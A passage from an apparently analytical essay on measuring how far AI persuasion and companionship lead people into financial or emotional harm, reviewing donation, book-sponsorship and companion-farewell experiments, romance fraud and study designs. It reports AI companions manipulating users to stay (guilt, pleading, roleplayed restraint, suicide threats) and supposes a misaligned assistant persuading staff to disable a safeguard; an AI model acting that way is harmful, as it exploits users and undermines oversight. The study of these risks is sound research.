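Participants in the finance experiments could also ask to see a professional adviser about applying their new strategy to their own finances. About 20% did so after talking to the manipulative AI and 17% after reading the cards, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People may ask for an adviser out of caution as well as conviction, so this isn't a clean test of persuasion. Still, the manipulative AI had a clear effect on a £1 bet but no clear effect on what people wanted to do with their own money.

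Differences between countries are another reason not to infer spending from beliefs. On policy and health, participants in India were more likely to commit money than those in the United Kingdom or the United States, even though fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs. These figures include all participants, even those who only read cards, so they show differences between the populations rather than the AI's effect on each.

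Akbulut and colleagues stopped short of "significant harm", the threshold in Article 5 of the EU AI Act, mainly because causing real harm would be unethical. They also wanted to detect many kinds of harm, and they point out that small harms to many people can add up to a large harm to society.

Small losses can add up, since a million people who each waste £1 have wasted £1 million, but this doesn't bring the experiments much closer to showing what the law requires. With only these results, a regulator could show that a model changes people's beliefs and their willingness to make a small bet. To show that it was likely to do someone serious damage, the regulator would need separate evidence connecting the small bet to a large loss, which the experiments were not designed to provide.

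In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in the experiments does not necessarily predict real-world behaviour. She adds that Google DeepMind is exploring ethical ways to study higher-stakes situations, such as conversations about deeply held beliefs. Finance and health are high-stakes areas, as her announcement says, but this does not mean that participants had much at stake.

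### Ten minutes on behalf of a charity

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* includes an experiment in which a persuader asked directly for a donation. The 2,888 participants chatted for about ten minutes with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with an AI that discussed something unrelated. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

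Compared with the unrelated conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus and the canvassers raised them by 6.6. The AI's lead of 14.7 points amounts to about 15p per person. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

The canvassers came from a firm that had previously raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors, or about £36 per donor. Their job is to find the few people who will give a substantial amount. The experiment rewarded getting a few more pence from everyone and confined the canvassers to typing. The AI was clearly better at this task, but we can't assume it would be better at getting £36 from a donor.

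The request was also benign. Save the Children is a real charity, and the AI was told to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. Someone who hears those facts and gives 50p may have made a good decision. The experiment therefore shows that conversation with an AI can persuade people to give money, but not that it can persuade them to give against their own interests.

In September 2026 the researchers invited participants back. Those from the donation experiment, who had talked to their partner about four and a half months earlier, received another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect. The AI's estimated lead over the canvassers was 1.4 points, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so a third of the original lead could have survived.

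Participants in the paper's earlier experiments on political attitudes returned after a median of ten months. The AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. The researchers had registered a plan in advance for the main experiments but not for the follow-up, so these figures deserve slightly less confidence.

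Persuasion that fades over months can still serve a fraudster, who needs the victim to stay convinced only until the transfer goes through. Fading matters more to a company that wants subscribers to keep paying. It might also matter if a bank holds a suspicious payment for a few days, but a follow-up after several months can't measure how much persuasion wears off in those few days. The participants also had no further conversations with the persuader about giving, whereas an AI companion could repeat its request every evening.

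### Choosing a book and paying for it

Buying something is closer to ordinary financial life than donating from a bonus. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a Kindle book to receive after the study. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Among people who used a search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote them. When the chatbot's users were warned and the books were labelled as sponsored, 55.5% chose one, which was not a statistically significant drop.

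Participants could then exchange the book for $1 in cash. Between 30% and 39% of each group gave up the dollar to keep the book, with no significant differences between groups, even though the chatbot had a very large effect on which free book people took.

Salvi and colleagues interpret this as a sign of genuine conviction, since people kept the promoted books as often as others kept books they had found for themselves. That seems fair. If about 35% of people kept their book whether or not it was sponsored, the chatbot raised the share of all participants who gave up a dollar for a sponsored book from about 8% (0.224 × 0.35) to 21% (0.612 × 0.35), without raising the total share who gave up a dollar.

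That difference could be decisive for the divorced man who lost £8,000. If he had already decided to invest the money somewhere, the AI only had to redirect it, and the book experiment suggests that AI is very good at that. If he had meant to leave it in a savings account, the AI had to talk him into a risk he wasn't planning to take. The book experiment found no effect of that kind, even when only a dollar was at stake.

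When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot and by about 1 percentage point in the search group. Most people who had kept a promoted book still wanted it.

In the pilot, almost everyone took the cash when the researchers offered $2 instead of $1. Raising the stakes can therefore hide an effect as well as shrink it, because an experiment of this size can't measure what makes people keep the book if hardly anyone keeps it.

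### From £1 to £500

Suppose someone wants to use the donation result to predict what would happen if an AI asked for £500 of a person's own money. With £1 at stake, the AI got people to give 15p more than the canvassers did. If that difference is a fixed amount, the AI would still get 15p more at £500. If it is a share of the money available, 14.7%, the AI would get £73.50 more. The experiment can't show which assumption is right, because both give the same amount at a stake of £1.

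In the petition experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly set each participant's bonus at £0.50, £1, £2 or £4. The AI raised gifts by £0.08 overall and by £0.12 among people with the two larger bonuses. If the groups were equal in size, the increase was about £0.04 among people with the two smaller bonuses. The larger bonuses averaged four times as much as the smaller ones (£3 against £0.75), and the effect was about three times as large, so within this range it grew almost in proportion to the stake. But the figures are rounded and uncertain, and the pattern may not hold at £500, which is 125 times the largest bonus.

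A request for a fixed sum is different because people can only accept or refuse it. Suppose that without persuasion half of people would hand over £1 and 1% would hand over £500, and that an AI raises the share who hand over £1 to 65%. If willingness to pay follows a bell curve and the AI shifts everyone's willingness by the same amount, the share who hand over £500 rises from 1% to about 2.6%. The effect is less than 2 percentage points, compared with 15 for the smaller sum, but the number of people who lose £500 more than doubles. Anyone extrapolating from small sums to large ones has to decide whether the percentage-point difference or the shift in willingness stays constant.

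The £1 was also a windfall. Participants who gave it away were no poorer than when they started, whereas someone with £500 in the bank may need it for next month's rent. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) cites research finding that people give away less when they have earned the money. Experiments with bonuses therefore probably overstate how readily people would part with their savings.

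The £1 at stake was also trivial, about five minutes' pay at the £12 an hour participants earned. Many people would consult a relative about £500 but not about £1.

But what counts as trivial depends partly on the setting. In *Split or Steal?*, Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012) studied a television game show whose contestants played for more than $20,000 on average. Contestants cooperated surprisingly often over sums that would normally matter to them but looked tiny beside the others on the show. The researchers call such sums "big peanuts". A fraudster who has spent a week talking about returns of £50,000 may be able to make £500 seem trivial in the same way, a tactic that no experiment with a fixed £1 bonus can measure.

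Participants also knew that researchers had arranged the conversation and were unlikely to rob them, which presumably made them readier to say yes. This trust could hide the effect of a relationship, because a bond with an AI may matter mostly by calming suspicion. If nobody is suspicious to begin with, an AI companion of six weeks and an unfamiliar AI might be equally persuasive, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the bond adds nothing.

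The persuader was a stranger in all of these experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* acknowledges that relationships can make messages unusually effective and that the AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust. Economic games also suggest that closeness matters. In *Proportion offered in the dictator and ultimatum games decreases with amount*, people offered a smaller share of their money to recipients who were socially more distant. If users feel close to a companion, it may get more from them than a stranger would. The comparison is loose, because those participants were giving to the person they felt close to, while a companion might recommend an investment fund.

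The windfall and the safe setting make £1 easier to obtain than £500, but the lack of a relationship may make the AI look less persuasive than a trusted companion would be. We don't know the size of either bias, so we can't correct for them by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

### What economists know about larger stakes

Economists have long worried that people behave differently when more money is at stake, and have tested this mainly with two games. In the dictator game, one person divides a sum with another, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the second person can reject the division, and then neither gets anything.

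Larney and colleagues combined 31 comparisons from 21 papers, covering 3,233 people, in which researchers varied how much real money was at stake. When the stakes were larger, people in the dictator game gave away a slightly smaller share, by 0.14 standard deviations. Offers in the ultimatum game barely changed (0.02), perhaps because people with more to lose are also more afraid of rejection.

The effect in the dictator game seemed to grow with the gap between the low and high stakes. Larney and colleagues fitted the line

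*d* = −0.048 + 0.243 × log₁₀(*ratio*)

where *d* is the fall in the share given, in standard deviations, and *ratio* is the high stake divided by the low one. Going from £1 to £500 gives a ratio of 500 and a fall of about 0.61 standard deviations, which is moderate. That figure is an extrapolation, however. No dictator study in the analysis had a ratio above 100, and in the typical one the high stake was only $20. The upward slope is also statistically significant only in a one-sided test.

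Studies with larger sums suggest that generosity declines but does not collapse. Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2021), in *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, asked people to commit part of a lottery prize to charity before they knew whether they had won. The share fell as the prize rose from €5 to €100 and €1,000, but it was still about 20% at €1,000. Giving away the whole prize, the most common choice in experiments of this kind, disappeared when the prize was large.

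*Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* describes 200 people in seven countries who each received $10,000 from a pair of wealthy donors. On average they spent more than $6,400 of it on others, including nearly $1,700 on donations to charity. But the money was a gift, and Larney and colleagues left out experiments with earned money to isolate the effect of the amount, so none of this evidence shows how people treat their own savings.

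Other behaviour changes as the stakes grow. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011) reports an experiment in northeast India with sums of up to 20,000 rupees, or about 200 days' wages. People became less likely to reject an unfair offer as the sum grew, and the rejection rate approached zero. When 200 days' wages are at stake, refusing a 10% offer on principle means giving up 20 days' pay, compared with a tenth of a day's pay when one day's wages are at stake.

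For link 3, it would help to know which of these patterns compliance with an AI follows. If handing over money on an AI's advice resembles giving, experiments with small stakes overstate the effect only moderately. If it resembles turning down an unfair offer, compliance that is common at £1 could be almost absent at £500. Romance fraud shows that some people still comply when the stakes are large, but its victims are a small and carefully selected group.

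We can't tell from Larney's results whether persuasion would add as much to giving at high stakes as at low ones, because the games only measure how much people give at each stake. People might give 40% of £1 and 20% of £500 without persuasion, and an AI might add 15 percentage points to both figures or only to the first.

### Varying the stake and the persuader together

An experiment could measure the missing quantity by randomly assigning both the sum and the persuasion. The lottery that Brañas-Garza and colleagues used would make this affordable. Researchers could tell participants that one in 100 of them will win a prize and ask them to decide before the draw how much of it they would give away. A £500 prize would cost £5 per participant. Half of the participants would play for £500 and half for £5. Within each group, half would first talk to a persuasive AI and the rest to a neutral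 one. Nobody could lose money they already had, so an ethics board could reasonably consider the risk minimal.

The confidence intervals in the donation experiment imply that the share people gave had a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points. On that basis, researchers would need about 900 people in each of the four groups to detect a drop in the effect from 15 points at £5 to 7.5 points at £500. Several AI persuasion experiments have been at least that large.

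One drawback of the lottery is that people may be generous with £500 they will probably never receive. Asking for money they have earned would be a harder test of the AI's persuasion. A month-long companion trial like Kirk and colleagues' pays participants for every session, so researchers could hold the payments until the end, when each person would be owed perhaps £40. The AI could then ask them to give some of it to a real charity. Researchers could randomise how warm the AI is and how much money participants build up, which would test links 2 and 3 in the same trial. A £20 gift is still far smaller than £8,000, but it would be the participant's own money, and the request would come from an AI they had known for a month.

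## Using evidence from relationships that researchers did not create

Even a trial that asked people for £20 after a month would involve far less time and money than a request for £8,000 after six months of companionship. Outside research, some people have talked to the same AI companion for years, and some have sent their savings to a fraudster. Researchers can study these people without having caused the bond or the loss. But they usually lack random assignment, so they need another way to estimate what would have happened to the same people without the relationship.

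### When a company changes the companion

A natural experiment is a change that researchers did not make but can use to compare people who experienced it with people who did not. Companies create one whenever they update or withdraw a model that users have grown fond of.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes how De Freitas and his colleagues used two such changes. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. Adult subscribers outside Italy lost the feature too, and some took the change as a romantic rejection. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which users reportedly found colder. The team classified 54,861 posts made to Reddit forums about the two products in the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to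 33% for ChatGPT. Users of both described their chatbot as "gone" or as having become someone else.

These are simple before-and-after differences, which equal the effect of the update only if nothing else changed that month. A control group would help to check this. Suppose that negative posts about another companion app, which had no update, rose from 15% to 20% over the same weeks. The estimated effect of Replika's update would then be

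(38 − 13) − (20 − 15) = 20 percentage points

This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both forums would have changed by the same amount without the update. Researchers can make this assumption more credible by showing that the two forums followed similar trends in earlier months. Replika and ChatGPT can't serve as controls for each other, because their updates came two and a half years apart. Still, it's very unlikely that something else caused a 25-point jump just after the update.

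A bigger problem is that the team counted posts, and the people posting may have changed. If a forum has 870 neutral or positive posts and 130 negative ones, 13% are negative. If contented users keep posting as before and negative posts rise to 533, the negative share becomes 38%. A few hundred upset people, or fewer if each posts several times, could produce that change even if most users were unaffected. Following the same accounts before and after the update would help, but would still miss people who never post.

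OpenAI had also announced GPT-5 in advance, so some users may have started complaining before the update. That would make the measured jump too small.

Not every complaint is a sign of attachment, either. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from #Keep4o, the campaign against GPT-4o's removal. Some users had built the model into their work, while others had a relationship with it. About 27% of the posts showed emotional attachment, such as by naming the model or calling it a friend, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*. Lai concluded that users protested collectively mainly because they had no choice about switching.

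For some users the loss was serious. Among the posts in De Freitas's study that expressed attachment-related loss, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, using terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". The researchers counted posts rather than users and had no clinical assessments. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, found that people's responses to an ending depended on whom they held responsible, how final it seemed and how human they considered the companion. The size of a backlash therefore partly reflects how the company handled the change, so it isn't a simple measure of how attached people were.

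### Why grief is not obedience

Distress at losing a companion is good evidence for link 1, since it is one of the four markers of attachment, but it is almost no evidence for link 2. A widow may grieve deeply for a husband whose financial advice she ignored. To learn whether a bond raises compliance, researchers have to observe how people respond to requests, and posts about losing a chatbot rarely involve one.

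A company could use an update to test link 2. Suppose a companion app suggests a free online course, always in the same words, and an update then makes the companion colder. Before the update, 10% of long-standing users and 5% of newcomers take the course. Afterwards, 6% of long-standing users and 4% of newcomers do. The colder manner presumably makes the suggestion less appealing to everyone, and the newcomers' 1-point drop measures that effect. The other 3 points of the long-standing users' 4-point drop would estimate what the bond had contributed.

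That estimate would be too high if long-standing users refused the suggestion because they were angry with the company. Suggesting a free course run by somebody else reduces this problem, because refusing it wouldn't hurt the company. Long-standing users may also differ from newcomers in how they respond to a change of tone. Even so, such a study would test compliance in relationships far older than any that a trial has created, without anyone losing money.

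### Taking an AI away at random

Researchers can also run a randomised trial on existing users by asking some of them to stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. Those who stopped for fourteen days became less lonely than the one-day group (p = 0.03), met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Some said they had asked people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI. The difference in loneliness was still present two weeks after they resumed using AI.

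The trial was about ordinary assistance, since 84.4% of participants used AI mostly for productivity, but its design could also work for companions. Researchers could pause the companions of randomly chosen users for two weeks and measure those users' distress. Once the companions returned, researchers could compare how willing the paused and unpaused groups were to follow a harmless suggestion from their companions. If the pause weakened the bond, the paused group should be less willing, though they could be more willing if they were relieved to have their companions back.

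The most attached users would probably not volunteer for a study that required a break from their AI companion. Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* describes a 45-year-old woman who considers herself married to her ChatGPT companion and is working with a human therapist to cut her time with it from fifteen hours a day to eight. Someone in her position might refuse a sudden two-week break, and a researcher should hesitate to ask for one.

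### What companion apps say when users leave

De Freitas's claim that five major platforms used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), an audit of how six companion apps responded to 200 farewells each. The abstract calls these 1,200 farewells "real", but GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four messages with a companion, said it was leaving and recorded the reply. Simulated users are acceptable here because the audit measured what the apps do, not how people respond.

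Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. They found no manipulative replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation.

The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. "You're leaving already?" is mild enough that many people would hesitate to call it manipulation. Excluding every reply that used this tactic would lower the average for the five apps to about 25%. The other manipulative replies included claims that leaving would hurt the companion, and stage directions in which it grabbed the user's arm.

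The audit does not show that anyone at these companies planned the replies. On three of the platforms, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and a language model can learn clinginess from fiction. Whether the replies were deliberate makes no difference to the user, but it matters for predicting what will happen next, because a company that earns more from longer sessions has little reason to remove behavior that lengthens them.

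De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments with people to find out whether the replies work. In the first, 1,161 adults talked to a companion for 15 minutes and then sent a farewell. They received one of six replies at random and could leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people only read an exchange ending with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

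| Reply to the farewell | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint at something left to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claim to need the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people talking longer than a neutral goodbye did. The most effective, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", did not make people significantly more likely to say they would quit. A company that tested these replies on its users would therefore learn to arouse curiosity and avoid pleading.

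However, the software told participants to say goodbye once the required time was up, so they may have been easier to keep in the conversation than people who had their own reason to leave. Further messages are also a poor measure of successful persuasion. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative farewell. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they wanted to go, and many people were just being polite to the chatbot.

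The extra time is also small. Users stayed 82 seconds longer after the most effective reply than after the neutral goodbye. If a user left once a day and the effect never wore off, this would add up to about eight hours a year. But in two sets of real conversations with modern companions, users said goodbye in only about 12%, which would reduce the total to around one hour a year. Heavy users would lose more time, because people said goodbye in over half of the longest conversations.

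De Freitas and colleagues also tested whether the tactic works better after a longer acquaintance. In an experiment with 1,160 people, hinting at something left to say was as effective after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. This shows that one commercial tactic doesn't need a relationship, so an estimate that attributed all the extra time to attachment would be wrong. The experiment is very little help in estimating what a relationship adds, because ten more minutes of conversation hardly create one and the tactic relies on curiosity, which a stranger can arouse as easily as a friend. Testing a tactic that relies on guilt would be more informative. Guilt did not explain any of the effects in the first experiment, but the researchers expected this after such a brief acquaintance and suggest that guilt might work in a closer one.

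### Sixteen romances

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, a diary and interview study by Chen and Hiniker, covers relationships that lasted from a month to two years. The researchers interviewed each of the 16 participants for about an hour, and 13 also shared parts of their chat histories. Six participants had fallen for general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, so these relationships aren't confined to apps that sell romance.

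Several participants described doing what a companion wanted or suggested. One lonely traveller sent her companion a photo of where she was. The companion claimed to have eaten at a good restaurant nearby, and she later found the place, although she knew the story was invented. Another said her companion's constant validation made her trust it more and ask for its judgement more often. A third began calling her real boyfriend her "boy best friend" because the companion reacted jealously. A man who had decided to leave the app Kindroid went back because the animated faces seemed so alive.

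These accounts fit link 2, but others in the same study show people resisting. The woman whose companion threatened suicide ended the relationship anyway, and was afraid to start a new one. Another user had based the companion on a book character with a mental illness, so the threat may have come from the role rather than from a company's plan to keep her.

The study can show that such things happen and suggest how, but it can't show how often. The researchers looked for people in AI romances, some of whom had posted publicly about them, and participants chose which conversations to share. The prompts also asked about memorable moments, so uneventful evenings are probably missing.

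One participant described how her bond with her AI boyfriend led her to spend money. When they argued, he would angrily block her, and she had to win him back. The argument used up her free messages for the day, so she had to pay to continue. Another participant said that a companion who shared his experience of autism was worth the $40 he paid. We don't know how much either person would have spent on a companion they cared less about.

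Broader spending figures are of limited use for estimating financial harm because they don't show how much each user spends. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) quotes a consultancy's forecast that the market for AI companions will reach about $141 billion by 2030. That could mean $141 a year from each of a billion people or $1,410 from each of 100 million, and only the second would suggest that many users were spending heavily. To estimate financial harm, we would need to know how spending is distributed among users, how it changes as a relationship develops and whether people regret it. App companies hold payment records that could provide most of this information. They could also randomise when the paywall appears to test whether users pay more readily during a quarrel with their companion.

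### Logs and surveys that follow users

Usage logs cover far more people than interviews can. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to search over 3 million conversations for emotional cues, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. Phang and colleagues later gave the number of conversations as over 4 million. OpenAI carried out this work alongside its four-week trial with MIT. The researchers found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional cues.

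An average can hide effects on the users of most concern. If one user in 500 had an intense bond with an assistant, a trial of 2,000 randomly chosen users would include about four such people, and even a very large effect on them would not be noticeable in the overall result. Researchers can look for these users in logs, but a classifier that detects affectionate language doesn't show whether someone would follow the assistant's advice or what else is going on in their life.

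Comparing heavy users with light users also raises two problems. *Reverse causation* means that the supposed effect is really the cause, as when loneliness leads people to use chatbots more. *Self-selection* means that people who choose heavy use already differ from those who don't. For example, they may be more likely to be ill or live alone. Either problem could explain why heavier users fared worse in the OpenAI and MIT trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

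Panel studies, which survey the same people repeatedly, can help with reverse causation. If people who used chatbots more in January have become lonelier by April than others who were equally lonely in January, April's loneliness can't have caused January's use. But a third factor might have caused both the chatbot use and the later loneliness. A divorced man, for example, might have started talking to a chatbot because his marriage had ended, and he might have grown lonelier over the following months even without it.

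Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. The results in their paper, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, depended on the measure. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory, and the dependence on the measure is another reason for it.

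*Living with AI Companions*, which surveyed Character.AI users over a year, found that sustained use predicted lower wellbeing, and its results suggest that reduced contact with other people explains the link. But an illness could produce the same pattern by leading someone to see fewer friends, talk to a chatbot more and feel worse. Most participants also never answered the second survey, and those whose lives had improved may have been less likely to reply.

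*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) adds a comparison group. According to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, the researchers compared the public Reddit posts of nearly 2,000 Replika users, from a year before to a year after each person first mentioned the app, with those of similar users. After the first mention, Replika users wrote more about their relationships but also showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. Matching people on what they have written in public is better than comparing them with everyone else. But it can't account for a bereavement that someone never posted about, which might be why they downloaded Replika.

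Randomised studies make it more plausible that chatbots cause some of the loneliness associated with their use. In an experiment with 12,365 French adults, people assigned to have personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days ended up lonelier than those who went about their normal lives (Fortune, 2026). In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI ended up less lonely. The effect is probably small on average, given that several trials with companions found no change in social health.

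Loneliness matters to an estimate of persuasion because fraudsters look for lonely people. If AI made people slightly lonelier, it could put more of them at risk of fraud without persuading anyone. But studies of loneliness and wellbeing don't measure compliance. Researchers could learn more about link 2 by adding a few questions to an existing panel: whether a chatbot had recommended a purchase or a major decision, whether the person had followed the recommendation, and how much it had cost them. Comparing each person's answers over time would at least remove the effect of stable differences between people, such as a trusting temperament.

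### Records of serious loss

Romance fraud has already caused large losses. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed five victims and 145 insiders from criminal operations in Southeast Asia. Of the insiders, 115 had done low-level work, most of them forced into it by traffickers, and 30 were more senior, including managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

The researchers mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, where 87% of the staff found targets and built trust with them, often by copying messages from a script. The other 13% included the senior staff who took the money, along with managers, launderers and technicians. This split suggests that AI could do most of the conversational work. But the 87% is a share of workers in a single division, and it doesn't mean that AI could carry out 87% of a fraud, because the remaining steps may be the hardest.

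The interviews also show that a victim's loss reflects more than the effect of the relationship. After weeks of friendly messages, the fraudsters show the victim an investment website that displays impressive profits. They often let the victim withdraw some money at first, which might convince even a cautious person who had no feelings for the fraudster. When victims later try to withdraw more, the website requires them to pay invented fees, and some do so in the hope of recovering what they have already put in. The bond, the apparent profits and the wish to avoid a loss all contribute to the final sum, and the interviews can't separate their effects.

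Official statistics show the scale of the damage but not its cause. The US Federal Trade Commission received nearly 70,000 reports of romance scams in 2022, with total losses of $1.3 billion and a median loss of $4,400. The average loss was roughly $18,600 per report, about four times the median, so a minority of very large losses makes up much of the total. Many victims never report what happened, and those who do may not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Gressel and colleagues cite a much larger estimate of more than $75 billion in cryptocurrency passing through criminal accounts over four years, but this covers all of the accounts' scam proceeds and doesn't separate out the share that came from relationships.

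Court filings describe some of the most serious alleged harms from chatbots. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued the developer of Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, alleging that its chatbot had drawn him into a harmful dependence. The other side may dispute such allegations, and a settlement leaves the question of cause undecided. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University team that is studying court documents from such cases because chatbot conversations are usually private. The documents can show how a relationship changed over months, which surveys rarely capture. But lawyers choose which messages to include, so a researcher would need the full logs to see whether the companion had also told the user to seek help.

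Lawsuits and fraud reports can't provide a rate of harm because they count only the people who were harmed. Suppose a criminal group takes money from 50 people. If its workers befriended 1,000 people, 5% of them paid, but if they befriended a million, only 0.005% did. The victims' stories would be the same either way. Gressel and colleagues found that workers collect details of each target's job, family and investment experience in the first few conversations, and that the team then decides whether to continue. A large share of the remaining targets could therefore pay even if very few of the people first contacted ever would.

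A rate alone would not measure the relationship's effect. We would also need to know how many similar people would have put money into the same website after seeing an advertisement. When a bank introduces a new warning, it could help by comparing customers who were already in contact with a fraudster when it took effect to customers whose payments went through just before. If a one-day delay stopped many transfers, that would show how easily the influence can be interrupted, but not whether it came from affection or greed.

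### Consent, access and people already harmed

Observing a relationship is less dangerous than creating one, but it can still wrong people. The divorced man's chat history contains his daughter's name and perhaps her problems, and she never agreed to let anyone study them. MIT Media Lab explains that OpenAI analysed the ChatGPT logs automatically, without people reading the conversations. This protects users from embarrassment in front of a researcher, but it isn't consent, and it makes the classifiers' mistakes harder to find. A reasonable compromise would be to search logs automatically for broad patterns and ask for explicit permission before linking a person's conversations to their survey answers or payments.

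Companies also control who can see the logs. OpenAI says its research with MIT is meant to guide the development of safer products, and the study could not have been done without the company's cooperation. But outsiders can't check the results against the raw conversations, and a company could decline to study whether affection makes people spend more. Independent researchers could publish their analysis plan first, then send their code to the company, which would agree to run it on the logs and release the results whatever they were. Academic review could not force a company to accept this arrangement, so regulators might have to require it.

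People who have already suffered a loss need more protection than an ordinary survey provides. Gressel and colleagues recruited scam workers through charities and survivor networks, interviewed only those who were physically safe and mentally stable enough to take part, and made no recordings. Chen and Hiniker interviewed participants before asking for their chats, so that people could get to know the researcher, and let them skip any part of the study. These precautions weaken the evidence because they leave out the people in the worst condition, but interviewing someone in crisis about a lost companion could seriously harm them. Researchers who use public posts should also paraphrase them, because anyone can search for a quoted sentence and find the grieving person who wrote it.

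Ordinary experiments can also bring up painful memories. After the first farewell experiment, one participant, who had signed up for a short paid chat with a bot, wrote on Reddit that the companion's reply had reminded him of a former girlfriend who threatened suicide if he left her.

Simulated users would avoid this, and the Carnegie Mellon team is exploring conversations between chatbots and AI systems that play people with different characteristics. Developers could use these conversations to check whether a companion starts asking for money after seven weeks. They wouldn't learn how many real people would pay, because simulated users have no money at stake.

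## Estimating the risk from partial evidence

An estimate of the risk has to combine results from different people, AI systems and requests. The assumptions used to combine them often matter more than the sampling error in any one study, so the estimate is useful only if those assumptions are clear enough for others to dispute.

### A procedure

1. Name the threat model: who is at risk, over what period, which act counts as harm, and what would have happened without the relationship.
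2. Enter the evidence for each link, with its confidence interval and a note of the people, the AI and the request behind it. Where no study exists, write "unknown".
3. List the assumptions that join the links.
4. Report a range, and say which assumption does most to widen it.

The threat model determines how large a risk has to be before it matters. A companion app harms its users one at a time, so the relevant figure is the share of users who suffer a loss each year. A misaligned assistant, however, may need to persuade only one person. If 1,000 employees each had a 0.1% chance of agreeing to disable a safeguard, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would agree would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. An individual risk of 0.1% would therefore be alarming in that setting, even though no ordinary trial could detect it.

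Combining evidence on separate links in the causal chain usually requires assuming that an effect carries over to people and subjects a study left out. That assumption calls for caution. Akbulut and colleagues found that results in any one of their three subjects (policy, finance and health) did not predict results in the others well, and 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries in the study showed a significant difference. They did not test companionship or romance.

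It also requires assuming that each link works the same way regardless of what produced the previous link. Trust that an AI earns by posing as a human may not have the same effect as affection for a companion that everyone knows is software.

### If weekly conversations add up

Suppose an AI argues for the same thing every week. To estimate how far it could eventually move someone, we need to know how quickly each conversation wears off. In the follow-up to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, an effect of 12.9 points on political attitudes had shrunk to 1.9 after a median of ten months. If the effect decays exponentially, losing the same fraction every month, its half-life is

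10 × ln 2 / ln(12.9 / 1.9) = 3.6 months

The confidence interval around the 1.9 runs from 0.4 to 3.3, which gives a half-life of anywhere between 2.0 and 5.1 months.

With a half-life of 3.6 months, 95.69% of an effect survives from one week to the next. If every conversation adds a fresh 12.9 points to whatever remains of the earlier ones, the total approaches

12.9 / (1 − 0.9569) = 299 points

That is impossible, because the scale has only 100 points. The running total would pass 100 at the tenth conversation.

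At the other extreme, each conversation might only restore the effect to 12.9 points, never taking it higher. In one intermediate case, the average person has 50 points left to move, and each conversation covers the same share of the remaining distance (12.9 / 50, or about 26%). The effect would then level off at about 44 points.

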